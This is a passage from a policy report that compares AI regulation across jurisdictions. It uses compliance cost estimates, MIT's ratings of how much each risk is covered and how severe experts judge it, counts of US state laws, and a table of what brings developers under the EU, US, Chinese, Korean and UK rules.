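| Event | Industry and period | Change in yearly pay for regulatory work | Change in comparison industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 law loosening oil and gas rules | Oil and gas extraction, 2005–08 | −$56 million | +$40 million |
| Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the rules that followed | Oil and gas extraction, 2010–14 | +$212 million | −$11.5 million |
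| Dodd-Frank Act on banks and markets | Finance, 2011–16 | +$2.2 billion | +$0.16 billion |

RegData's word counts tracked the same events less accurately. They rose for oil and gas after the 2005 law, although it removed requirements. After Dodd-Frank they rose sharply for insurers, which the law barely affected. Simkovic and Zhang argue that payrolls are the better measure because companies cut compliance staff when rules ease, and because wages also reflect state law, court decisions and private lawsuits, which a count of federal rules leaves out.

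The oil figures also suggest that visibility affects spending. Spending fell after the 2005 law and rose by almost four times as much after the 2010 spill, which filled the news for months, although drilling had not become safer in 2005 or more dangerous in 2010. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the law mostly concerned work on land and the spill happened at sea. Some of the extra $212 million may also have paid lawyers to handle claims from the spill.

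The index measures changes better than levels. It put regulatory work at 0.3% of American private-sector wages in 2016. A later version, in Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic's *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (2023), put it at 1.34% to 3.33% for 2002 to 2014, and an OECD paper, *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, put it at 4.2% for 2024. Much of the difference comes from which jobs each estimate counts, since regulation did not increase tenfold between them.

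Payroll data also leave out the cost of rules that make companies buy equipment, close a line of business or stay out of a market. For AI, they would omit spending on computers for safety tests and the effect of any outright ban. But a laboratory that chose to hire more safety engineers would look more heavily regulated, because "safety" is one of the search words.

### Savings from the Digital Omnibus

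The EU has also published estimates of how much companies save when rules are relaxed. The European Commission (2025) said its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law, could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Most of that concerns data and cybersecurity. For the AI Act, Eunews (2025) reported savings of at least €225 million a year from relief for smaller companies, such as simpler technical documents.

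The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticizes the Commission for counting savings but not costs. Ending companies' duty to train staff in AI, for example, would save them €222.75 million a year, but governments were supposed to encourage training instead, which also costs money. Another proposal would have let companies skip a public register if they considered their systems exempt from the high-risk rules. It would have saved 1,485 companies €100 each, or €148,500 a year, but made it harder for officials to find companies that had wrongly exempted themselves.

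Postponing the high-risk duties probably matters more than either. At the 2021 study's upper figure of €726 million a year, a 16-month delay puts off nearly €1 billion of spending. Companies that prepared early save much less, and the €1 billion does not account for harm that the duties might have prevented during the delay.

### California and New York

California has official cost figures for its rules on everyday automated decisions but not for its law on frontier models. This is because state agencies have to publish an assessment of any regulation with an economic impact above $50 million, but the legislature does not have to do the same for bills.

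In a 2024 assessment, the California Privacy Protection Agency estimated that its rules on automated decisions would cost $834 million in the first year, as part of a wider package that would cost $3.5 billion. In May 2025 the agency narrowed the rules, mainly by limiting them to software that replaces or largely replaces human judgement. CalMatters reported that the estimate fell to $143 million and that the agency expected 90% of the businesses originally covered to fall outside the narrower rules.

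The total cost fell by 83% while the number of covered businesses fell by 90%, so the average cost per covered business rose by about 70%. If all 52,326 businesses in the agency's assessment were covered at first, the average rose from about $16,000 to $27,000. California cut the total burden, but a company still covered could see no relief.

The fiscal analyses of SB 53, California's law on frontier models, cover what the state would spend on tasks such as receiving incident reports, enforcing the law and planning a public computing cluster. New York's fiscal notes on bills such as the RAISE Act also cover public budgets. Neither state's documents give an official figure for what developers would spend on compliance.

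The closest thing to an estimate is an informal exercise from 2025, in which Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute asked several chatbots how many hours a developer would need to comply with an earlier version of the RAISE Act in its first year. The answers ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours, and at $200 an hour the highest would cost $560,000. Chatbots have no record of developers complying with such a law, so these figures are guesses about paperwork, but they are good enough to compare orders of magnitude.

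### Three ways to rank the same rules

Suppose ten developers fall under the RAISE Act and each pays $560,000. For a developer's revenue, this estimate uses Anthropic's, which was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), or $68 billion a year at that pace. The comparison is a company that has just passed the revenue threshold in California's privacy law, about $27 million a year.

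| Measure | Automated decisions (California, revised) | Frontier models (RAISE Act) | Heavier burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total first-year cost | $143 million | $5.6 million | Automated decisions |
| Cost per covered firm | $27,000 | $560,000 | Frontier models |
| Share of a firm's yearly revenue | 0.1% | 0.0008% | Automated decisions |

The ranking by compliance cost reverses twice as the measure changes. Critics who think California has its priorities backwards can cite the total cost, which is 25 times higher for software that screens tenants and job applicants than for models that might help to build a weapon. Defenders of the laws can cite the cost per business, which is 20 times higher for a frontier developer than for an ordinary business. But the ordinary business pays over 100 times as large a share of its revenue.

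Total cost helps in deciding whether a rule is worthwhile for society, but it rises with the number of firms covered, even if the duty is mild. Cost as a share of revenue helps predict which companies will struggle or leave the market. Cost per firm is the least bad of the three for testing whether more dangerous activities face stricter demands, since it comes closest to what a regulator asks of one party. But it also depends on how many systems a firm runs, which can range from a single risky model to hundreds of harmless tools.

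Measured by cost per firm, these laws fit the catastrophic-potential account unless California's revised rules cover about 250 businesses or fewer. In that case, the rules' average cost would match or exceed the developers' $560,000.

The other two results depend on counting only paperwork. If the RAISE Act made each developer spend an extra $50 million a year on testing and security, ten developers would spend $500 million, more than three times the total for automated decisions. That would be 0.07% of revenue, still a little below the ordinary business's 0.1%.

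### How far to trust the forecasts

Researchers have checked forecasts of regulatory cost in older industries. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predictions for 28 rules with what researchers found after the rules took effect. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three.

For EPA and OSHA rules, the predicted cost of each unit of pollution or exposure removed was often accurate, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. Predicted total costs were too high largely because the rules removed less than officials had expected, either because officials had misjudged the starting levels or because some companies did not comply. In those cases the benefits were probably overestimated too, so the high totals do not simply mean that regulation is cheaper than people fear. Predicted unit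 costs were consistently too high only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, where companies found cheaper methods that nobody had foreseen.

The 2021 forecast for the AI Act has already proved wrong in this way. Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022 and predicted high-risk compliance costs of €347 million to €726 million for 2025, but no high-risk duty applied that year. Companies spent money preparing, but the forecast was wrong mainly about timing and coverage, and more careful estimates of hours and wages would not have corrected those errors.

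Figures from industry have different problems. DIGITALEUROPE's *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023), a trade association's study of the draft law, is based on interviews with nine start-ups and small firms, all nominees for the association's own award. These firms can describe which duties confuse them, but a sample this small and selective can't establish an average cost. Companies that hope to soften a law also have little reason to underestimate its cost.

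Work that firms would do anyway is hardest to account for with frontier developers, because the largest ones already test their models and publish safety frameworks. If a developer spends $100 million a year on this work and would spend $95 million without a law, the law costs $5 million. But a developer under pressure from rivals might cut its spending to $40 million next year if no law prevented it. The law would then cost $60 million, and nearly all of its benefit would come from preventing the cut. An estimate based on what companies do today would miss both that cost and that benefit.

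Delay is the largest gap in these estimates. The Standard Cost Model prices hours of work, so it assigns no cost to a compulsory wait that requires no work. The UK government says its estimates of administrative burden leave out second-order effects such as changes in behaviour or a "cooling effect". For a frontier developer, these effects could cost far more than the paperwork. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, and a regulator held it back for 30 days. At the third-quarter rate of about $185 million a day, the company would forgo roughly $550 million, about a thousand times the $560,000 for filings. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such a wait, but if a later law did, a cost estimate based on hours and wages would barely change.

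## Scoring AI laws and policies against lists of risks

Researchers can rate how well each AI law or policy deals with each risk on a list. These ratings show which dangers a law addresses, while word counts and cost estimates measure how much it requires. If experts also rate how severe the same risks are, comparing the two sets of ratings is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether AI regulation tracks hazard.

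MIT researchers produced both sets of ratings using one list of 24 risks, condensed from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. The list includes privacy breaches, discrimination, weapons development, and AI that pursues its own goals.

### How a language model rated a thousand documents

The laws and policies come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which is maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes AGORA as a continually updated collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents from the United States and elsewhere. It is meant to cover documents written in direct response to modern machine learning. It mostly excludes general laws on fraud or monopolies, even where they apply to AI companies.

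AGORA also includes documents that are not legally binding. The Emerging Technology Observatory's update *AI innovation and security executive order, Ghana's National AI Strategy, state docs* lists Ghana's strategy and a recommendation-algorithm bill that had only been introduced in the US Senate.

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) set out in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* to have a language model rate the whole archive. According to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then rated more than 950 documents. It rated how well each document covered the 24 risks and 14 economic sectors, such as finance and health care.

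In April 2026 the team extended the ratings to more than 1,000 documents and changed the scale. According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, in the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven, the team cut the scale from five grades to three (no coverage, minimal coverage and good coverage) because the shorter scale was more reliable. The team also rewrote the instructions to the model to make the model less overconfident.

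Six documents is a small sample for checking a method used to rate a thousand, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, says a systematic validation is still under way. The initiative has also found that the model rates documents too highly when they contain governance language. Coverage is a loose measure of regulatory intensity, because a voluntary standard that discusses a risk thoroughly could presumably earn the same grade as a statute with heavy fines.

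### The most and least covered risks and sectors

The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the five risks that the most documents cover and the five that the fewest cover. Its *AI Governance Map* does the same for sectors.

| | Risks | Sectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Most covered** | Security flaws in AI systems; governance failure; lack of capability or robustness; loss of privacy; lack of transparency | Public administration; scientific research; information; national security |
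| **Least covered** | AI welfare; multi-agent risks; devaluation of human effort; power centralisation; environmental harm | Accommodation and food; administrative and support services; real estate |

The results are fairly stable. In the 2025 pilot, which used the longer scale, security flaws and transparency also scored near the top, while AI welfare, multi-agent risks (harm from AI systems interacting with one another) and the devaluation of human effort scored at the bottom.

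The table's entry for "governance failure" is unusable. The term means that rules and oversight fail to keep pace with AI. Almost every AI law is an attempt to govern, so a model that looks for governance language will find this risk nearly everywhere. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model had misapplied the term and that readers should not conclude the risk is well covered.

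The other four involve subjects that governments regulated long before chatbots, such as data protection, computer security and product reliability. An official can ask for a security audit or a privacy notice, but has no similar routine for checking whether AI has devalued human effort. The MIT team suggests similar reasons, including the maturity of a topic in policy debates and the availability of legal and technical frameworks. This supports enforceability better than visibility as an explanation, since most people never see a security flaw in an AI system, while newspapers often write about lost jobs.

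### How 272 experts rated the same risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of the 24 risks might do by 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for transparency.

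For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The full scale defines each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which are shown here.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Damage to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | None, but serious injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
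| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, instructed experts to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm by whichever harm reached the highest level. A risk's expected severity is the average level, weighted by the points assigned to each level. *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which an expert assigns 20% to level 1, 30% to level 2, 30% to level 3, 15% to level 4 and 5% to level 5, for an expected severity of 2.55.

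The five risks that experts rated most severe were dangerous capabilities (AI with abilities such as deception or weapons design), competitive dynamics (a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. Their scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so their order means little. Experts also gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no new precautions.

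The scale puts both $100 billion in losses and a million deaths at level 5, its top level, which in effect values a death at $100,000. That is far below the lowest value in the studies Morrall used for older industries. A mainly financial risk can therefore reach the top level with far less harm than a deadly one. New York's RAISE Act would count 51 deaths as a catastrophe, but they reach only level 3 on this scale.

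Averaging the levels also hides the worst cases. A risk that is certain to cause a $10 million loss scores 3. A risk with equal chances of no harm and a $100 billion loss also scores 3, although its expected loss of $50 billion is 5,000 times larger. The chance of reaching level 5 is a better measure for testing whether rules follow catastrophic potential.

### Rating harms that have not happened

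The Delphi experts had few accident records of the kind that exist for older industries. They could use figures for cybercrime, but they disagreed most about risks with no history, such as AI that pursues its own goals, and especially about how likely the worst outcomes were.

Saeri and colleagues recruited people for their knowledge of AI risks rather than their record of accurate predictions. They point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than successful forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than their peers. The participants' estimates are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms, but this is a weak check because a 10% estimate would pass even if the true value were 1%.

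The percentages also look odd when combined. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the risks this way, because a single event could count under several headings. For example, a devastating cyberattack might belong under weapons, dangerous capabilities and security flaws.

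Some participants were unsure what to count. One described a formula for kidney function that works worse for certain patients and has kept some of them from getting transplants. They asked whether all the resulting deaths count as harm, or only those beyond what the alternative would have caused. Another thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the annual cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, which is a catastrophe on this scale even though no single event would look like one.

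The ranking would still be right if experts exaggerated every risk by the same factor. But different experts rated different risks, so part of the gap between two risks may reflect differences between the experts who rated them. A separate question avoids this problem by asking all 272 experts to name the three risks that worried them most from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralisation with 24%, then disinformation, loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities with about 22% each. Three of these five are also on the severity list. Overreliance on AI was the eighth most common worry but only twentieth by severity.

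The ratings also measure risk rather than hazard, because the experts assumed that existing precautions would continue. Privacy and security might rank below the top five partly because many rules already cover them, just as precautions made the chlorine plant look safe.

### Coverage compared with severity

The MIT researchers present coverage and severity separately, so the comparison below is this report's own. It covers only the top and bottom of each list. A rank correlation over all 24 risks would use more information but would also treat a difference of 0.01 between two severity scores as real.

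None of the five most severe risks is among the five most covered, and one, power centralisation, is among the five least covered. The table also includes environmental harm, which is not among the five most severe risks but has a large chance of catastrophe.

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | The same with practical precautions | Coverage in AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
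| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Middle |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Middle |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Middle |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Bottom five |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% | Middle |
| Environmental harm | 3.44 or less | 17% | 12% | Bottom five |

"Middle" means a risk is in neither the top five nor the bottom five for coverage. Most of the figures come from Saeri and colleagues, but the 17% for environmental harm and the 7% for false information come from PPC Land, a trade publication.

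If coverage closely followed severity, the two top fives should share several risks. But two lists of five drawn at random from 24 would share about one risk on average, and none 27% of the time. In 73% of random draws, at least one severe risk would also be among the five least covered. The result is what we would expect if coverage and severity were unrelated, and it doesn't show that lawmakers neglect the most severe risks in particular. Replacing the severity list with the experts' top worries gives the same result, with none of those worries among the five most covered risks and power centralisation among the five least covered.

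Power centralisation is the clearest mismatch, since it is near the top of both expert lists. The experts define it as AI concentrating power and wealth among those who own the strongest systems. The way CSET built the archive may explain part of the gap, because the main law against concentrated economic power is competition law, which is much older than AI. But competition law covers only some of this risk, since it can block a merger but does little about a government that uses AI to hold on to power.

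Environmental harm has a similar explanation. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 28 new state laws on data centres in the first half of the year, separately from laws on AI. Several deal with electricity costs, and one in Idaho limits the water that data centres can buy for cooling. A search limited to AI laws would miss these laws.

Another possible defence of the lawmakers is that precautions work better against some risks than others. Under the total-cost formula, the right burden depends on how well precautions work as well as on the size of the harm. The precautions column shows that the experts thought practical precautions would remove about 60% of the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics but only about 30% from environmental harm, which might justify different rules for the two. This can't explain the low coverage of power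 centralisation, where the experts expected precautions to remove nearly 40%, not far below the 45% for dangerous capabilities.

The list also separates risks that laws treat together. Security flaws in AI systems are the most covered risk, and a rule that makes a company protect its model from theft also makes it harder for thieves to build weapons with it. Some rules aimed at moderate risks may therefore also reduce severe ones. Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that precautions on a single general-purpose model can reduce many risks at once.

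### Coverage compared by sector

The match is better for sectors. The experts rated how vulnerable each of the 14 sectors was to each risk, taking into account how much it depends on AI and how badly a failure would hurt it. They rated information, finance and national security the most vulnerable, and information and national security are among the four most covered sectors in AGORA. Accommodation and food is low in both vulnerability and coverage. Arts and entertainment, which the experts also rated low, was among the three least covered sectors in the 2025 pilot.

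A random list of three sectors would include at least two of the four most covered about 18% of the time, so the match could be due to chance. It could also result from how the model classified AI developers. The "Information" sector includes data processing, telecommunications and publishing. If the model put AI developers there or under scientific research, those sectors would score high because they make AI, regardless of how vulnerable they are to it.

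Public administration probably tops the coverage list more because legislatures can easily give orders to their own agencies and enforce them than because of the hazard involved. *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* (University of Florida Public Utility Center, 2026) counted 223 state bills on the public sector's own use and oversight of AI, almost twice as many as on consumer protection, the next most common theme. A state that requires its police to disclose when AI wrote a report avoids a lobbying fight with an industry and can check the reports itself.

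Finance is the main exception. The experts rated it highly vulnerable, but it is not among the four most covered sectors. Banks already follow long rulebooks that contain little about AI specifically, so AGORA probably understates how closely regulators watch them.

### Twenty-one documents and 29 risks

In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 prominent documents against 29 risks, using a scale that takes enforcement into account. The documents include the EU's AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed at a 2023 summit, and the safety frameworks of AI companies. A document scores 0 if it does not mention the risk, 1 if it only acknowledges the risk, 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licences or an oversight body back these up.

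The average score was 0.64. After Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the 168 combinations of document and category scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% (three or four combinations) scored 3. Almost all of the 3s went to the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

The average is less alarming than it sounds because laws specialise, and nobody expects a rule on medical devices to deal with bioweapons. If each of the 21 documents dealt fully with six risks, including enforcement, and ignored the other 23, each risk would have about four enforceable documents on average, yet the average score would be 0.62. The share with enforcement is stronger evidence of a gap, because 21% of combinations of document and risk would score 3 in this example, and Franklin found almost none.

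Franklin concludes more broadly that governance follows "institutional capability as opposed to risk magnitude". He means that documents cover the risks for which their writers already have tools, such as safety tests and disclosure. The average scores by category are as follows.

| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 1.04 |
| Governance and institutions | 0.85 |
| Security and conflict | 0.73 |
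| Long-term and existential | 0.67 |
| Information | 0.62 |
| Operations and infrastructure | 0.48 |
| Human and societal | 0.35 |
| Economic and systemic | 0.30 |

The claim is plausible, but the matrix can't support it because it doesn't measure how large any risk is. Its ranking would also fit the opposite claim quite well, since many people expect the worst disasters to come from several of the most covered categories, including AI that escapes control and the use of AI in conflict. The Delphi ratings are mixed evidence. They support paying attention to weapons and dangerous capabilities, but they also place inequality and unemployment among the serious dangers, and economic risks get the least coverage in the matrix.

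The choice of documents also affects the ranking. Franklin selected them partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which partly accounts for the high score for alignment. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks each score 2.3 on security and conflict, and OpenAI's scores 2.0, compared with 0.5 for the AI Act. Without those three voluntary frameworks, the average for security and conflict drops from 0.73 to about 0.49. Companies can also rewrite such frameworks at any time. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2026 report in *Time* that Anthropic had dropped its main safety pledge.

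Power centralisation is an awkward case for Franklin's theory. Competition authorities can block mergers and impose large fines, so if governance followed institutional capability, this risk should have plenty of coverage. Franklin could answer that the authorities' tools don't count because different people write AI policy. That would narrow the theory to the claim that AI documents deal with what AI companies and AI officials already know how to do.

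### What US states have enacted

AGORA and Franklin's matrix both mix laws with non-binding documents, so counts of enacted laws are a useful check. In *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for clients, counted 136 AI-related laws enacted by 21 November 2025, out of 1,136 bills.

| Main content | Laws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on deepfakes | 65 | 48% |
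| Duties on private developers or users of AI | 26 | 19% |
| No duties, such as study groups and permission for tests | 26 | 19% |
| Duties on government bodies only | 19 | 14% |

Only one of the 136 laws, California's SB 53, deals with catastrophic harm. New York's RAISE Act followed before the end of the year. Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counts laws somewhat differently and puts the 2025 total at 159. On that count, about 1% of the year's state AI laws dealt with catastrophic harm.

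States had enacted another 109 AI laws by 1 July 2026. None was a comprehensive law on frontier models, though Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers, and Illinois legislators had passed the bill that became SB 315. The most common subject was companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. California and New York passed laws on them in 2025, and 14 states followed in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. At least six new laws restrict how health insurers use AI.

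These numbers look like strong evidence that regulation follows visibility, since fake pictures are easy to notice. The MIT list puts sexual deepfakes under fraud, scams and manipulation, which is not among the five most severe risks.

The ratio of 65 laws to one exaggerates the difference in effort, however. A state prosecutor needs a state law to charge somebody over a deepfake, so covering the whole country may take 50 separate laws. California can reach most of the leading American developers with one law, since they are based or do business there. A hundred narrow criminal laws may also cost companies less than a single safety law.

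SB 53 is a small piece of evidence against visibility as an explanation. It requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The public can't see these models, and lawmakers acted before any of them had caused a well-known disaster.

The shift to chatbots has at least two explanations. Parents had sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers, and the cases made national news, which fits the visibility explanation. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an order that threatened to challenge state AI laws in court and named child safety and data centres among the subjects states could still regulate. Brennen thinks the order may have steered legislators towards those subjects. If so, some of the change between 2025 and 2026 reflects what the federal government would tolerate and is weak evidence about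 either hazard or visibility.

Over the same period, broad laws against discrimination by algorithms almost disappeared from the agenda. Their supporters could cite prominent examples of biased software, so visibility alone was evidently not enough to keep them there. Wilson's account of organised interests fits better, as it does for Colorado's retreat.

The state counts also disagree with the AGORA results. Deepfakes dominate state laws, but AGORA's most covered risks, such as security and privacy, have little to do with them, probably because most of its documents are American and most of those are federal. Which risks AI law appears to emphasize therefore depends on the collection used.

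How researchers sort documents can matter as much as which documents they choose. University of Florida researchers found 64 bills on biometrics and deepfakes among all those that states considered in 2025, while MultiState found that states passed 65 laws on deepfakes alone. Every law starts as a bill, so the two teams must have defined the category differently. The Florida team may, for example, have put a bill about sexual deepfakes of children under child safety.

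In the Delphi ratings, experts said that developers of general-purpose models, governments and standards bodies bear the most responsibility for reducing nearly every risk. But of the 26 state laws in 2025 that put duties on private companies, 16 apply only to businesses that use AI, such as health insurers and landlords' software suppliers. The other ten apply to developers, and six of those are about chatbots or software that poses as a nurse or therapist.

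## Comparing jurisdictions by what triggers their AI rules

AI rules vary more between countries than the models sold there do. Much of the difference lies in the trigger, the fact that brings a company under a rule. A government can regulate a developer based on the computing power used to build its model, its revenue, what customers use its system for, or how many people the system reaches. Lawmakers who care mainly about hazard should choose triggers that track hazard, even when officials find them awkward to check. But comparisons between countries are easy to get wrong, as researchers who study older risks have found.

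### One hundred risks picked at random

David Vogel, an American political scientist, argued in the early 2000s that the United States had regulated health, safety and environmental risks more strictly than Europe until about 1990, and that Europe had since become the stricter of the two. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, tested this claim on a random sample instead of on well-known cases.

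The researchers gathered 403 lists of risks, mostly from academic research, and merged the entries into 2,878 distinct risks. They drew 100 at random and looked up the European and American rules on each one for every year from 1970 to 2004. For each year, they scored a risk +1 if Europe's rules were stricter, −1 if America's were, and 0 if the two were equal or they could not tell. They rated their confidence in each score from 0 to 3 and gave doubtful scores less weight.

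Suppose Europe banned a chemical in 1980 and the United States followed with an identical ban in 1995. The chemical scores +1 for 15 years and 0 for the other 20, an average of 0.43. If the researchers' confidence was 2 out of 3 throughout, the weighted average is 0.29. The method therefore gives credit for acting early as well as for acting strictly.

| Pattern, 1970–2004 | Number of risks |
|---|---|
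| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Shift towards greater European strictness | 21 |
| Shift towards greater American strictness | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

The average over all risks and years was +0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them, and neither differs significantly from zero. Only five of the 100 risks showed a full flip-flop. The weighted average rose by 0.06 between the first five years and the last five, equivalent to three risks in 100 switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. Two researchers scored every risk separately, and their weighted scores differed by 0.10 on average, more than the shift, although both found the same slight drift after 1990.

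The study has limits that matter for AI. It dates a rule from its enactment and does not measure enforcement. It scores a slightly stricter rule the same as a much stricter one, and it weights all risks equally. If one of the 100 risks were an engineered pandemic, a complete reversal in the rules on it would move the average by 0.02, the same as a complete reversal in the rules on ski lifts.

### Why famous cases mislead

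Vogel used case studies to defend his view at length in *The Politics of Precaution* (2012). Several reviewers sided with him in a law journal symposium on his book and a rival volume built partly around the random sample. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied to those reviewers in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013).

Two reviewers complained that the sample focused on details and missed the overall pattern, and one of them thought Vogel had better captured Europe's cautious character. Wiener and colleagues replied that political rhetoric is not evidence of policy. Vogel said he was studying only important risks caused by business. Wiener and colleagues went back to their sample, judged that at least 80 of the 100 risks were caused by business, and found all five flip-flops among them. That raises the share of flip-flops from 5% to about 6%.

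Vogel and another reviewer suspected that the shift towards Europe being stricter would look larger if important risks counted for more. Wiener and colleagues answered this less convincingly, pointing out that American rules had been stricter since 1990 on tobacco and fine-particle pollution, which kill more people than almost anything else in either book. But their answer relies on a few prominent cases, the method they object to. They never weighted the sample by harm, so the study can't show whether Europe or the United States is stricter where hazard is greatest.

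They are right about famous cases, though. A risk often becomes famous because two governments disagree about it. Hormone-treated beef and genetically modified crops caused transatlantic trade disputes, while hardly anyone writes about a risk that both sides regulate the same way. If five risks in 100 flip, the chance that four picked at random will all be flips is about one in 780,000, but an author who looks for flips can still find enough to fill a book.

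Whether the EU or the United States looks stricter on AI depends on which risks are compared. The best-known comparison makes the EU look stricter because it has a comprehensive AI Act and the United States has no comparable federal law. But Virginia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent in 2019, five years before the EU told its member states to do the same. Under the 2005 method, which counts state laws, the United States would be ahead on this risk for those five years. A fair study of AI would start from a full list of risks, such as the 24 in the MIT ratings, and score every one, including those that attract little attention.

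### Four obstacles to measuring strictness

*Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations* (Brunel and Levinson, 2016) lists four other obstacles to such comparisons, each with a counterpart in AI: multidimensionality, simultaneity, industrial composition and capital vintage.

Multidimensionality means that rules differ in several ways at once, so no single scale fits them all. In the older study, American rules let ozone exceed the legal limit on one day a year, while the EU allowed 26 days but set a lower limit. In AI, China makes providers register many public chatbots with the government, the EU bans most software that infers workers' emotions, and neither has the other's rule. Whether China or the EU is stricter depends on how much weight each rule is given.

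Strictness and harm affect each other, a problem called simultaneity. A bad accident can lead to a strict law, and a strict law can make a dangerous activity look harmless, as in the hypothetical chlorine plant example. AI laws can also change how much harm is recorded. California has required frontier developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, so it may soon have more known incidents than places without a reporting requirement.

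A jurisdiction's mix of industries also affects its average burden. The AI Act is the same in every EU country, but a country with a developer of general-purpose models will have higher compliance costs per AI company than one whose companies only sell customer-service software. A researcher who measured strictness by average cost would find a difference between two countries with the same law.

Environmental rules often apply to new factories but not old ones, so a factory's obligations can depend on the age of its equipment, or capital vintage. Similarly, the AI Act's high-risk duties mostly do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. If one company launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and another launches a nearly identical one in January 2028, only the second has to comply from the outset. Postponing the duties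 therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to meet them.

The earlier working paper *Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency* proposed a measure built from emissions data. AI has no equivalent of emissions monitoring, so for now researchers have to compare the rules themselves.

### What brings a company under the rules

The table lists the main AI rules in seven places as of December 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) shows the text of the EU's Act with this year's changes marked. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes the Korean, Chinese, British and US federal rules up to mid-August. Computing power means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

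| Place | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Listed uses; for the most capable general-purpose models, 10²⁵ operations | Bans on some uses; risk management and human oversight for high-risk uses (postponed); disclosure; testing, security and incident reports for the most capable models | Banned uses: 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million. Most other breaches: 3% or €15 million | Military and national security; research before release; open models from some duties, unless they are among the most capable |
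| California (SB 53) | 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in yearly revenue for the fullest duties | Published safety framework; incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation | Lighter duties below the revenue line |
| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Registration; published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | University research |
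| South Korea | Listed uses; 10²⁶ operations; generative output | Risk management; human oversight for listed uses; labels; a local representative for large foreign firms | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Defence and national security |
| China | Offering a service to the public, especially one that can sway opinion | Security assessment; registration; content controls; labels | Depends on the underlying law, for example 5% of turnover for serious breaches of data protection | Anything not offered to the public, including internal use and research |
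| United Kingdom | Sector of use, under existing law | Existing regulators apply five common principles; frontier testing is voluntary | Set by each sector's law, for example 4% of turnover for data protection | No AI statute to be exempt from |
| US federal | Existing law, by use; sexual deepfakes | Platforms must remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request; voluntary commitments for six companies | None for releasing an unsafe model | Almost everything outside existing law |

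### Computing power

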